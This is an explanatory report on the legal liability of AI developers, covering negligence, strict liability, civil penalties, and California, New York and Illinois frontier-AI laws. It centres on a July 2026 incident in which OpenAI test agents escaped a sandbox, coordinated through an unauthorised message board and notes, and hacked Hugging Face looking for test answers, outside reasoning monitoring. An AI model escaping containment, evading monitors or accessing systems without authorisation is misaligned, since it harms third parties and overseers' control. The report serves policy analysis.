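# Legal liability of AI developers for safety incidents: civil penalties and other ways of enforcing safety duties

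## What it means to hold an AI developer liable

Liability is legal responsibility for causing harm or breaking a rule. A court or public authority can force a liable company to pay or to change what it does. For AI developers, liability includes lawsuits by people their systems have harmed, as well as penalties and orders that do not require a victim. Most of the law is older than the technology. Legislatures wrote anti-hacking and consumer protection laws with human wrongdoers in mind, and courts have barely begun to apply them to software that works out its own steps. A useful example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by experimental agents that OpenAI built.

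### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, programs that plan and take actions towards a goal with little human direction. They ran in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards in its released products so that the test would show the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the agents got out of the sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. They were looking for the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from one experimental model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

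Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because they measure different things. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days between 9 and 13 July, including time spent on other companies' systems. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) reproduces Hugging Face's figure of roughly two and a half days for the time inside its own infrastructure.

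In that time, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. So the harm the two companies have described consisted of exposed data and secrets, and the cleanup.

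Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI flagged odd activity on its own network, and on 20 July the two companies compared their findings and saw the same stolen credentials in both investigations. A day later OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". California, which has since sued the company, gives a different account of the discovery. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. By OpenAI's own dates, the company noticed by itself that something was wrong but needed Hugging Face's evidence to tie its agents to the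 attack, which had by then been over for a week.

The earlier dates matter more to a lawyer. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same family of tests, and the people on call advised that the run need not stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. After repairing it, OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI also concedes that its system for monitoring what models write as they reason did not cover these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already tuned its monitors knowing what had happened.

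OpenAI locked away the experimental model and paused one kind of training on the models it meant to release next. In late August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It describes the cost and delay as significant, but it chose these measures itself and could have chosen others.

### Who could make OpenAI pay or change

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim. It could sue for damages, the money a court orders a wrongdoer to pay the person harmed. Many such claims rest on tort, a wrong other than a breach of contract for which the injured person can sue. The most likely tort here is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The case would centre on the warnings of May and June. OpenAI would presumably answer that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. That answer would not help under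 strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for the harm it caused however careful it was. But American courts mostly keep strict liability for defective products and a few unusually dangerous activities, and an escape from an internal test does not fit easily into either category. If the conduct is bad enough, a court can add punitive damages, a sum above the victim's loss meant to punish and deter.

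A statute can also let private parties sue those who violate it, which lawyers call a private right of action. The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, contains one. According to *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, a hacked company can try to recover losses under the act, including lost business and the costs of investigation and repair.

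At the end of July, Hugging Face did not want to sue. Novak (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. Delangue spoke of "good conversations" with OpenAI and said it had been a good partner. He had also asked for the full records of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Novak took Delangue to be hinting that Hugging Face is too small to fight a leading AI developer in court. A right to damages has no effect unless its holder uses it, and a victim that does business with the wrongdoer may well prefer a deal. The $100 million is the amount Hugging Face chose to request and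 does not indicate the size of the loss.

A New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, did sue. On 29 September 2026 it asked a San Francisco court for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the group wants the court to bar OpenAI, and the agents it builds, from entering computer systems without authorisation. The group alleges that about 700 agents took part in the July attack, and it asks for no damages. Because it was not hacked itself, it has to explain why a court should hear its case. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

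Although hacking is already illegal, an injunction forbidding it matters if the company hacks again. The company would then be in contempt of court, and the judge who issued the order could punish it for that alone.

The state can bring its own claims without Hugging Face's consent. A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not the breach harmed anyone. In American states, the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, often brings these cases and usually asks for several remedies at once. In an ordinary example from June 2026, unrelated to AI, the California Attorney General's *Consumer Protection* page announces a settlement with a mortgage company, subject to court approval. The company must change how it treats homeowners and pay $1.6 million in civil penalties and $3 million in relief to consumers, which is the only part that helps make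 up for past losses.

Alabama's attorney general issued OpenAI a subpoena, a compulsory demand for documents or testimony, to find out whether the company's safety controls had fallen short of state consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware's justice department, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, has also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California went further and sued on 16 November (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Besides civil penalties and an injunction, California wants the court to end a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares.

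None of these officials can order OpenAI to stop on their own authority. An agency with power over an industry sometimes can, and a company that objects to such a regulator's order has to go to court to overturn it. Aviation authorities ground aircraft this way. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter that fifteen attorneys general sent to OpenAI after the attack, calling on it to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely. A regulator with authority over AI testing could have ordered this, but the attorneys general could only demand it, with a possible lawsuit if OpenAI refused.

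### Whether anyone committed a crime

A criminal sanction is a punishment, such as a fine or imprisonment, that a court imposes after a conviction. Delangue called the attack a crime, and the security expert Bruce Schneier asked in August why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Schneier compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet and led to its author's conviction. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Robert Morris deliberately released a program written to enter other people's computers, even if he did not intend the damage, whereas OpenAI set its agents a task inside an environment it believed was closed.

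That difference matters because most ordinary criminal statutes require proof that the accused acted "knowingly", meaning aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal (Just Security). When the accused is a company, a person must have had that knowledge. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out that corporate guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and that an AI system has no intent in the criminal-law sense.

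Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that the Act might still apply to a company that switches off safeguards on a model with hacking skills and leaves it any link to outside networks. They point to a clause that punishes a person who "recklessly causes damage", and think such a company might be reckless in this sense. But the same clause applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, so recklessness about the damage is not enough on its own. A prosecutor would still have to find someone at OpenAI who meant the agents to enter somebody else's systems, or who deliberately avoided finding out. Alston & Bird also expect intent to be hard to prove when an agent acts in ways that nobody anticipated, though they add that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could make a difference.

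OpenAI's own chronology includes warnings that nobody acted on and safeguards that were off. But by that account, the staff on call on 27 June knew only that agents were misusing an internal service, not that they would attack a third party. An executive order of June 2026 directed the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, but it did not change the definition of the crime. On the published facts, a conviction looks unlikely, and a civil negligence claim looks much easier to prove.

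### Before the harm and after it

Some of these instruments enforce rules that bind a developer before anything goes wrong. If a statute had required developers to monitor every test of a model that can hack, OpenAI would have violated it on the day the tests began, and the state could have collected a penalty even if every agent had stayed in the sandbox. A claim for damages requires a loss, so a negligence claim would have had very little basis when agents first reached the internet in May.

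Rules made in advance require legislators to know which precautions matter. Few would have thought to forbid agents in separate tests from leaving each other notes, but those notes turned out to matter a great deal in July. Liability after the event leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who knows the system best and has money at stake. However, damages come only after the harm, and in the worst cases they may cover little of it. A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay for the full harm it might cause, so the threat of damages deters it less.

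The state can penalise a developer for breaking a rule before anyone is harmed, and it can also sue after harm, as California has done. Victims can almost never sue until they have been harmed, unless a statute gives them a private right of action to enforce the rule itself. They know their losses better than any official does and have a reason to press the claim, but Hugging Face's conduct suggests they may also have reasons to drop it. An attorney general has no commercial relationship to protect, but has limited staff and many other cases. Victims and attorneys general must both learn of an incident before they can act, so newer state laws require developers to report some kinds of incident.

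### Developer, deployer, user

At least three parties might be held liable for what an AI system does: the developer who trains the model, the deployer who uses it in a product or business, and the user who gives it a task. If a user tells an agent to break into a bank, the case is fairly simple because the agent is a tool, and Alston & Bird expect courts to treat it as one. Cases with vague instructions are harder, and depend on whether the user could have foreseen that an agent with those abilities would gain unauthorized access.

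In one case, a court has already focused on the developer rather than the user. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser whose agent shopped in Amazon customers' accounts, with the customers' passwords and consent. The judge thought Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims because it had told Perplexity to stop, and Amazon did not need to show that a human had directed each visit. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal.

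A recent California statute, AB 316, also prevents defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system they developed, modified or used acted autonomously. The statute does not settle which of the possible defendants was at fault, and the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

In the July incident, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user at once, since it had trained the models, was running them and had set the task. That makes the incident an unusually clear example. In a dispute over a released model, the developer will normally blame a customer who altered it or a user who abused it, and will sometimes be right. But the developer decides how to train a model, how to contain it and which safeguards to build, and no deployer or user can do much about a model that breaks out before its release. Questions about safety duties therefore start with the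 developer, and the rest of this report concentrates on the developer as defendant.

In outline the instruments compare as follows, though individual statutes depart from the pattern.

| Instrument | Who starts the case | What they must prove | Who gets the money | Does it require harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | The state, usually through an attorney general or a regulator | That the company broke a rule | The state | No |
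| Damages | The person harmed | A loss that the defendant caused, and usually negligence or the breach of a statute; under strict liability, no carelessness | The person harmed | Yes |
| Punitive damages | The person harmed, in the same suit | Conduct much worse than carelessness | The person harmed; some states take a share | Yes |
| Injunction | The state or a private claimant | A breach of the law that is continuing or likely to recur | Nobody | No, a threat can be enough |
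| Regulator's order | The regulator, without going to court first | That the conditions in its statute hold | Nobody | No |
| Criminal sanction | A public prosecutor | The offence, usually including knowledge or intent, beyond reasonable doubt | The state, if the sentence is a fine | Depends on the offence |

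## How penalties and damages affect a developer's spending on safety

A developer that expects to pay for carelessness has a reason to spend money on precautions. Economists have worked out how large the expected payment must be to motivate enough precaution. Their models assume that a company adds up its costs and picks the cheapest course. Real companies do this imperfectly, but the models are useful because they show when a fine or damages award would fail to motivate even a company that calculates well.

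Suppose a developer plans to test a model that can hack. If it escapes, it will do $100 million of damage to other companies. Without monitoring, the chance of an escape is 5 per cent, so the expected harm (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $5 million. A monitoring system costs $1 million and cuts the chance to 2 per cent, and so the expected harm to $2 million. Skipping the monitoring would save the developer $1 million but increase the expected harm to other companies by $3 million.

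### Fines and the chance of being caught

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice, in which people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Risk-neutral people, who care only about the average outcome, are deterred by the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. Becker showed that if the state could catch every offender at no cost, the right fine would equal the harm done by one more offence. If catching offenders costs money, the fine should cover that too.

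In practice the state misses many offenders. Let h be the harm from a breach, p the probability that the state detects and penalises it, and F the fine. The developer expects to pay pF, so it bears the full cost of the harm only if F is at least h/p. In the example, h is $3 million. If the state penalises one breach in four, a fine of $3 million costs the developer $750,000 on average. That is less than the $1 million it saves, so it skips the monitoring. To cover the harm, the fine would have to be at least $12 million, or $300 million if the state penalised only one breach in a hundred.

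Any fine above $4 million would have changed this developer's decision. The state rarely knows how much a company saves by breaking a rule, but it doesn't need to know if it sets the fine at h/p. The developer then skips the monitoring only if monitoring costs more than the $3 million of harm it prevents, and in that case the money is better spent elsewhere. Under Becker's theory, some offences are therefore acceptable, and an offence should be eliminated altogether only when the harm always exceeds the gain and enforcement costs nothing.

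Becker gave reasons to doubt that the state could save on inspectors by catching almost nobody and imposing very large fines, as the formula also seems to suggest. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. People who like risk also respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment, and early studies of seven American felonies, including robbery and burglary, mostly found that pattern. AI companies may not respond the same way, but they, like anyone else, cannot pay a fine larger than everything they own.

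The same arithmetic works for damages if p is the chance that a victim sues and wins. If only half of all victims sue and win, and damages equal the loss, the developer pays for only half the harm. Punitive damages could in principle make up the difference, but courts award them for outrageous conduct, not just because a wrong was hard to trace. The value of p falls when a victim such as Hugging Face prefers a deal to a lawsuit. A duty to report incidents raises p, provided that developers have some incentive to comply.

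### Negligence and strict liability

In a negligence case, the court has to decide how much care was enough. The best-known test, the Hand formula, comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, was ruling on a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank after its owner left it without an attendant. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). The precaution is required if B is less than PL. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone on board during working hours.

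Under the formula, the developer must monitor the test of the hacking model, because monitoring costs $1 million and removes $3 million of expected harm. Suppose the developer could also run the test on physically isolated machines for another $2 million. That would cut the chance of escape from 2 to 1 per cent but remove only $1 million more of expected harm, so the formula does not require it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) put the same idea in general terms, stating that the efficient level of care minimises the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm.

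The developer's own costs, in millions of dollars, depend on the liability rule as follows.

| Precautions | Cost of care | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Monitoring and isolation | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Monitoring is the developer's cheapest choice under both negligence and strict liability, so the two rules produce the same care. They differ in whether the developer runs the test at all. Suppose the test is worth $2 million to the developer. Under negligence, it pays $1 million for monitoring, owes nothing if the agents escape anyway, and runs the test. But the test costs society $3 million once the remaining harm is included, which is more than the test is worth. Under strict liability, the developer would face the whole $3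 million and would cancel. A company that takes due care under a negligence rule does not pay for the harm it still causes, so it has too little reason to limit risky activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) is the standard treatment of this difference.

There is a serious argument for strict liability in AI because much of the risk depends on how many powerful models a company trains and how often it tests them. A court in a negligence case will readily ask whether a test had enough monitoring, but seldom whether the company should have built the model at all. Strict liability also spares courts from working out the right precautions for a technology that few judges understand.

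However, the example leaves out benefits to other people. Defenders can learn what to expect from tests of hacking ability, and the developer usually earns nothing from that. A developer that must pay for all the harm its tests do but cannot charge for all their benefits may run too few of them. Whether strict liability would improve matters therefore depends partly on which activities it discourages, and that cannot be determined from the model.

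### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Both rules work less well when the company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay all the damages it might owe. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident with $100,000 of liability. This person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

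A developer worth $50 billion might run a system that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer cannot lose more than $50 billion, so under strict liability it expects to pay only $500 million a year. If the system earns the developer $3 billion a year, the developer will keep it running, even if the total benefits to everyone are well below $5 billion a year. If a precaution would remove the risk at a cost of $2 billion a year, it would be worthwhile for society, but the developer would spend no more than $500 million a year on it.

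Negligence can give the developer a stronger incentive here than strict liability. Suppose a precaution costs $300 million a year and halves the risk, which cuts the expected harm by $2.5 billion. Under strict liability, it lowers the developer's expected liability from $500 million to $250 million, which saves the developer less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, if courts treat the precaution as due care, it removes the entire $500 million of expected liability, so the developer would take the precaution. Shavell describes the incentive to take care as stronger under negligence for this reason. If the precaution cost $600 million, however, the developer would refuse it under either rule, even though its benefit to society would be more than four times its cost.

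A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reaches the opposite ranking for care that costs money, as most AI safety work does. Shavell had assumed for simplicity that care takes only effort, but acknowledged in a note that money spent on care leaves less for victims to collect. The smaller payout offsets a little of what the company spends on care. With the figures above, spending $300 million on the precaution lowers the expected payout by only a further $1.5 million, so negligence still produces more care. The effect would matter more if an accident were likely.

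The developer also has little reason to insure. If it bought cover for the full $500 billion, nine-tenths of the premium would go towards losses it would never have borne. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory. The developer could probably pay less than $50 billion in damages, because much of its value rests on the sales that investors expect, and those expectations would collapse after a disaster, when victims would be claiming compensation.

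A penalty for breaking a safety rule avoids part of this problem because the state can impose it before any loss occurs. Suppose the law requires the $300 million precaution and the developer skips it, adding $2.5 billion of expected harm a year. If inspectors find half of such breaches, dividing the expected harm by the chance of detection gives a fine of $5 billion. That fine would hurt a $50 billion company, but the company could pay it. The threat of damages fails here because it depends on collecting $500 billion from the same company after the event. The penalty can work only if lawmakers have identified the right precaution and somebody checks whether developers take it.

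### Choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983; published as a journal article in 1984) considers how far to rely on lawsuits after harm and how far on rules made in advance. Shavell's answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought that existing law, viewed broadly, was sensible in leaving typical torts mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly. Frontier AI has features of both typical torts and these serious hazards.

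A developer knows more about its models than a regulator does, including how it trained them and what it would cost to contain them. OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving in May and June 2026, when an outside regulator would probably have seen nothing. This advantage favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the company. But the advantage is smaller than it would be for the owner of a familiar machine, and OpenAI misjudged what its staff saw. A regulator that received reports from several developers might also notice patterns that none of them could see alone.

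Whether a developer can pay depends on the size of the harm. A leading developer could presumably afford to compensate the victim of an incident like July's. If an AI system helped to cause a pandemic or crippled a country's power grid, the losses could exceed any developer's worth, and the calculation for the $50 billion company would apply. For harms that large, this test strongly favours regulation.

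The chance of escaping suit also weakens a developer's incentive to spend on safety. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it, and might never have found out if it had kept worse records or the developer had been less willing to come forward. Tracing harm to a particular model is likely to be even harder when an unknown user is running it. And if an AI system does a little damage to each of a million people, none of them may lose enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

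Liability is slightly cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts spend money on a case only after something has gone wrong, while taxpayers fund inspectors every year. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* recommends the tort system for very unlikely events, since writing and enforcing regulations is slow and expensive. But it recommends regulation when companies are too poor to pay for the injuries they cause. A catastrophe caused by AI could be both very unlikely and too expensive for the developer to cover, so the two recommendations conflict. The case against regulation is weaker for frontier AI, because inspecting a handful of developers is much cheaper than inspecting thousands of factories.

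For catastrophic harm, the choice between liability and regulation should depend more on the developer's inability to pay than on its superior knowledge or the cost of inspectors. That knowledge protects other people only if the developer has a reason to use it, and in the worst cases the developer would bear only a small fraction of the loss. For losses that a company can cover, liability is the better choice, as long as victims can identify the company and are willing to sue.

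### Why economists favour using both

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right level of safety. Regulators know too little about each company's risks, so a uniform rule will require too much of some companies and too little of others. Liability lets companies adjust their precautions to what they know about their own risks, but they have less incentive to take care when they might escape suit or be unable to pay. Shavell concluded that using both is generally better. A regulatory minimum requires precautions from companies that do not expect to pay for the harm they cause, while liability gives the others a reason to exceed it.

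In the earlier example, physical isolation was not worth its $2 million price. Suppose another developer has a model that is three times as likely to escape. Its chance of escape is 6 per cent with monitoring alone, and isolation cuts that to 3 per cent. This removes $3 million of expected harm, so isolation is worth buying. A regulator who cannot tell the two models apart might reasonably require only monitoring from both developers. But the second developer knows its model is more dangerous, and if it expects to pay for the harm from an escape, it will isolate the test without being told to.

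Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue for using liability and regulation together because companies often cannot predict what a court will regard as careful. Prediction is especially hard with a technology as new as AI. If a developer thinks there is only a 15 per cent chance that a court would find it negligent for skipping monitoring, its expected liability is 15 per cent of $5 million, or $750,000. Monitoring costs $1 million, so the developer will skip it. A more nervous developer might spend too much because it fears a harsh judge. A rule that requires monitoring in advance means the first developer can no longer skip it on the chance that a court would not find it negligent.

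Kolstad and colleagues add that when regulation works alongside liability, the regulator should set a lower standard than would be right for regulation alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, completed the argument by supplying an assumption it needed.

A legislature may set a modest minimum safety standard because it expects liability to push careful companies above it. If the legislature then protects every company that meets the minimum from being sued, nothing pushes companies to do more, and the standard is too low. Anyone who proposes such protection therefore needs to show that the standard is strict enough to work without lawsuits.

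Combining liability with safety regulation also helps when money cannot fully compensate the victim. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* examines accidents that kill or seriously injure the victim, so that damages cover only part of the loss. Potential victims in these cases can also change their own exposure to the risk. Negligence liability alone is then inefficient, and the best policy may combine it with safety rules. An AI developer might therefore have too little incentive to prevent deaths even if it could pay every award a court made against it.

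### When a fine becomes a price

All of this assumes that a fine discourages the conduct it punishes. The best-known evidence against that assumption is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for each child whose parent came more than ten minutes late. The other four were the control group.

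More parents came late during the twelve weeks in which the fine applied. Lateness eventually settled at almost twice its earlier level and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini had set out to test the theory of deterrence, which predicts that a penalty will reduce the behaviour if nothing else changes. They attributed the increase to a change in how parents saw the extra time, from an imposition on the teacher that they felt guilty about to a service they could buy.

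An AI developer might respond in the same way. Its engineers may run a safety check because they think it would be wrong not to. If the law attaches a small fine to skipping the check, a manager can budget for the fine and approve the launch without feeling guilty. If companies are like parents in this respect, repealing the fine would not restore the old attitude, so a badly designed penalty could weaken safety even after it is gone.

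But the day-care fine closely resembled a price. Living Economics, a teaching website, points out that the charge was the same however late or often a parent came, and that the centres added it to the monthly bill. Few people besides the teachers and other late parents knew who had paid, so there was little shame in paying. The fine was also small, and we can't infer from the experiment how parents would have responded to a fine of 500 shekels.

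In Becker's theory, a fine is supposed to work like a price. If 10 shekels had covered the full cost to the teachers, the extra lateness would have left no one worse off, because parents would have paid for the extra time they used. A fine below h/p is too low to work this way. The $3 million fine for the developer that skipped its monitoring was only a quarter of h/p, so it set too low a price on endangering other people.

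The objection is stronger for conduct that most people would not allow at any price, such as releasing a model that helps to make biological weapons. An injunction or a regulator's order suits such cases better because it forbids the conduct outright. For ordinary breaches, a state can make a penalty less like a fee by raising it with the harm and with each repeat breach, and by publishing the finding of fault. These measures do not guarantee that companies will respond as the theory predicts, but a study of ten day-care centres is weak evidence that they will not. Field studies of companies that have paid fines are better evidence.

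## Civil penalties in the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and all three laws include civil penalties. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. They all cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose corporate groups had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

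The laws mostly address catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might escape its developer's control.

### The four breaches in California's law

California's penalty clause is two sentences long. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer is liable if it does any of the following:

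- fails to publish a document that the law requires, or to send it to the state, in a form that complies with the law
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it manages that risk
- fails to report a critical safety incident, the kind of serious event that developers must tell the state about
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework, the published document in which it explains how it manages catastrophic risk.

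The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. The clause does not define severity, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give the danger, the length of the delay and the company's degree of fault. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The clause does not mention intent or carelessness, so a developer is liable whether it forgets to publish a document or deliberately withholds it, though the penalty for forgetting would presumably be smaller. The law does exempt statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

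Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them. The clause also provides only for monetary penalties, so an attorney general who wants a court to make a developer change its practices has to rely on some other law.

### When a company breaks its own promises

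The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law lets the developer decide what to say on each topic. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards and asks companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that neither law explicitly requires any specific test.

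However, once the developer has published its framework, it must follow that framework. Suppose one company promises to monitor every internal test of a model that can hack, and another promises to apply "monitoring appropriate to the risk". Both run the same test with no monitoring. The first company has clearly broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million. The second was no more careful, but it can argue that it judged monitoring unnecessary, and it would probably win because its promise was vaguer.

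SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI left its July tests outside its monitoring of models' reasoning. Whether that breached this part of the law depends on exactly what OpenAI had promised about those tests. The danger of leaving them unmonitored affects only the size of the penalty.

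A developer can also weaken its promises later without anyone's approval, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Companies face some limits on how little they can promise. They must say something about all ten topics, and New York requires them to describe the topics "in detail". Researchers, journalists and competitors will also read the result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported SB 53 in a letter that the Assembly committee reproduced. It argued that the leading companies already published such documents, but might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete if no law required them. This argument is reasonable for companies that had already made specific promises, since they would have to weaken them in public, but less convincing for a new company writing its first framework on its lawyers' advice.

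SB 1047, California's earlier attempt at a frontier AI law, dealt with vague promises better than SB 53. A vague safety protocol reduces a developer's legal exposure under SB 53, but it would have counted against the developer under SB 1047. The earlier bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms such as mass casualties, and to write safety protocols specific enough for an outsider to check whether they had been followed. In judging reasonable care, a court would have considered whether the developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models.

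### The penalties in New York and Illinois

New York's penalties apply to the same four breaches as California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same maximums and adds a fifth breach, failing to have an independent audit. Both acts state that they create no private right of action. In Illinois, the money goes into a fund connected with the attorney general's office.

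The penalty section of New York's amended act, like California's, provides only for monetary penalties, although Gluck's January 2026 comparison lists an injunction among New York's remedies.

New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the state's cost of running the law. A developer that operates a frontier model in the state without a current statement, or fails to correct false information in it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of any unpaid share. A state agency can impose the penalty after a hearing, without suing. The laws prohibit a developer from operating a frontier model in either state until it has filed, but one that did so for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties.

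| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| No current disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

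The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. That was three days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, but the final text delays only some duties until then. During 2027, Illinois will be able to penalise a misleading statement or an unreported incident, but probably not a developer's breach of its framework, because the act won't require developers to write one until 2028.

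New York and Illinois cannot yet seek penalties under their acts, which are not in force. California has been able to since January 2026, and its November suit against OpenAI asks for civil penalties. The $1 million cap applies only to penalties under section 22757.15. Any penalties the state claims under other statutes follow the rules of those statutes.

### How the maximum fell

For a first violation of SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the market price of the computing power used to train the model. For later violations, the maximum would have been 30 per cent. The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximums for those models would have started at about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked for damages, punitive damages and an injunction.

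These percentages applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. According to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), legislators had removed criminal penalties from earlier drafts and added the requirement of harm or imminent threat. The law firm thought these changes reflected the technology industry's concern that the law would stifle innovation.

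Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which might give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. In the published part of his veto message, he did not object to the size of the penalties, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors".

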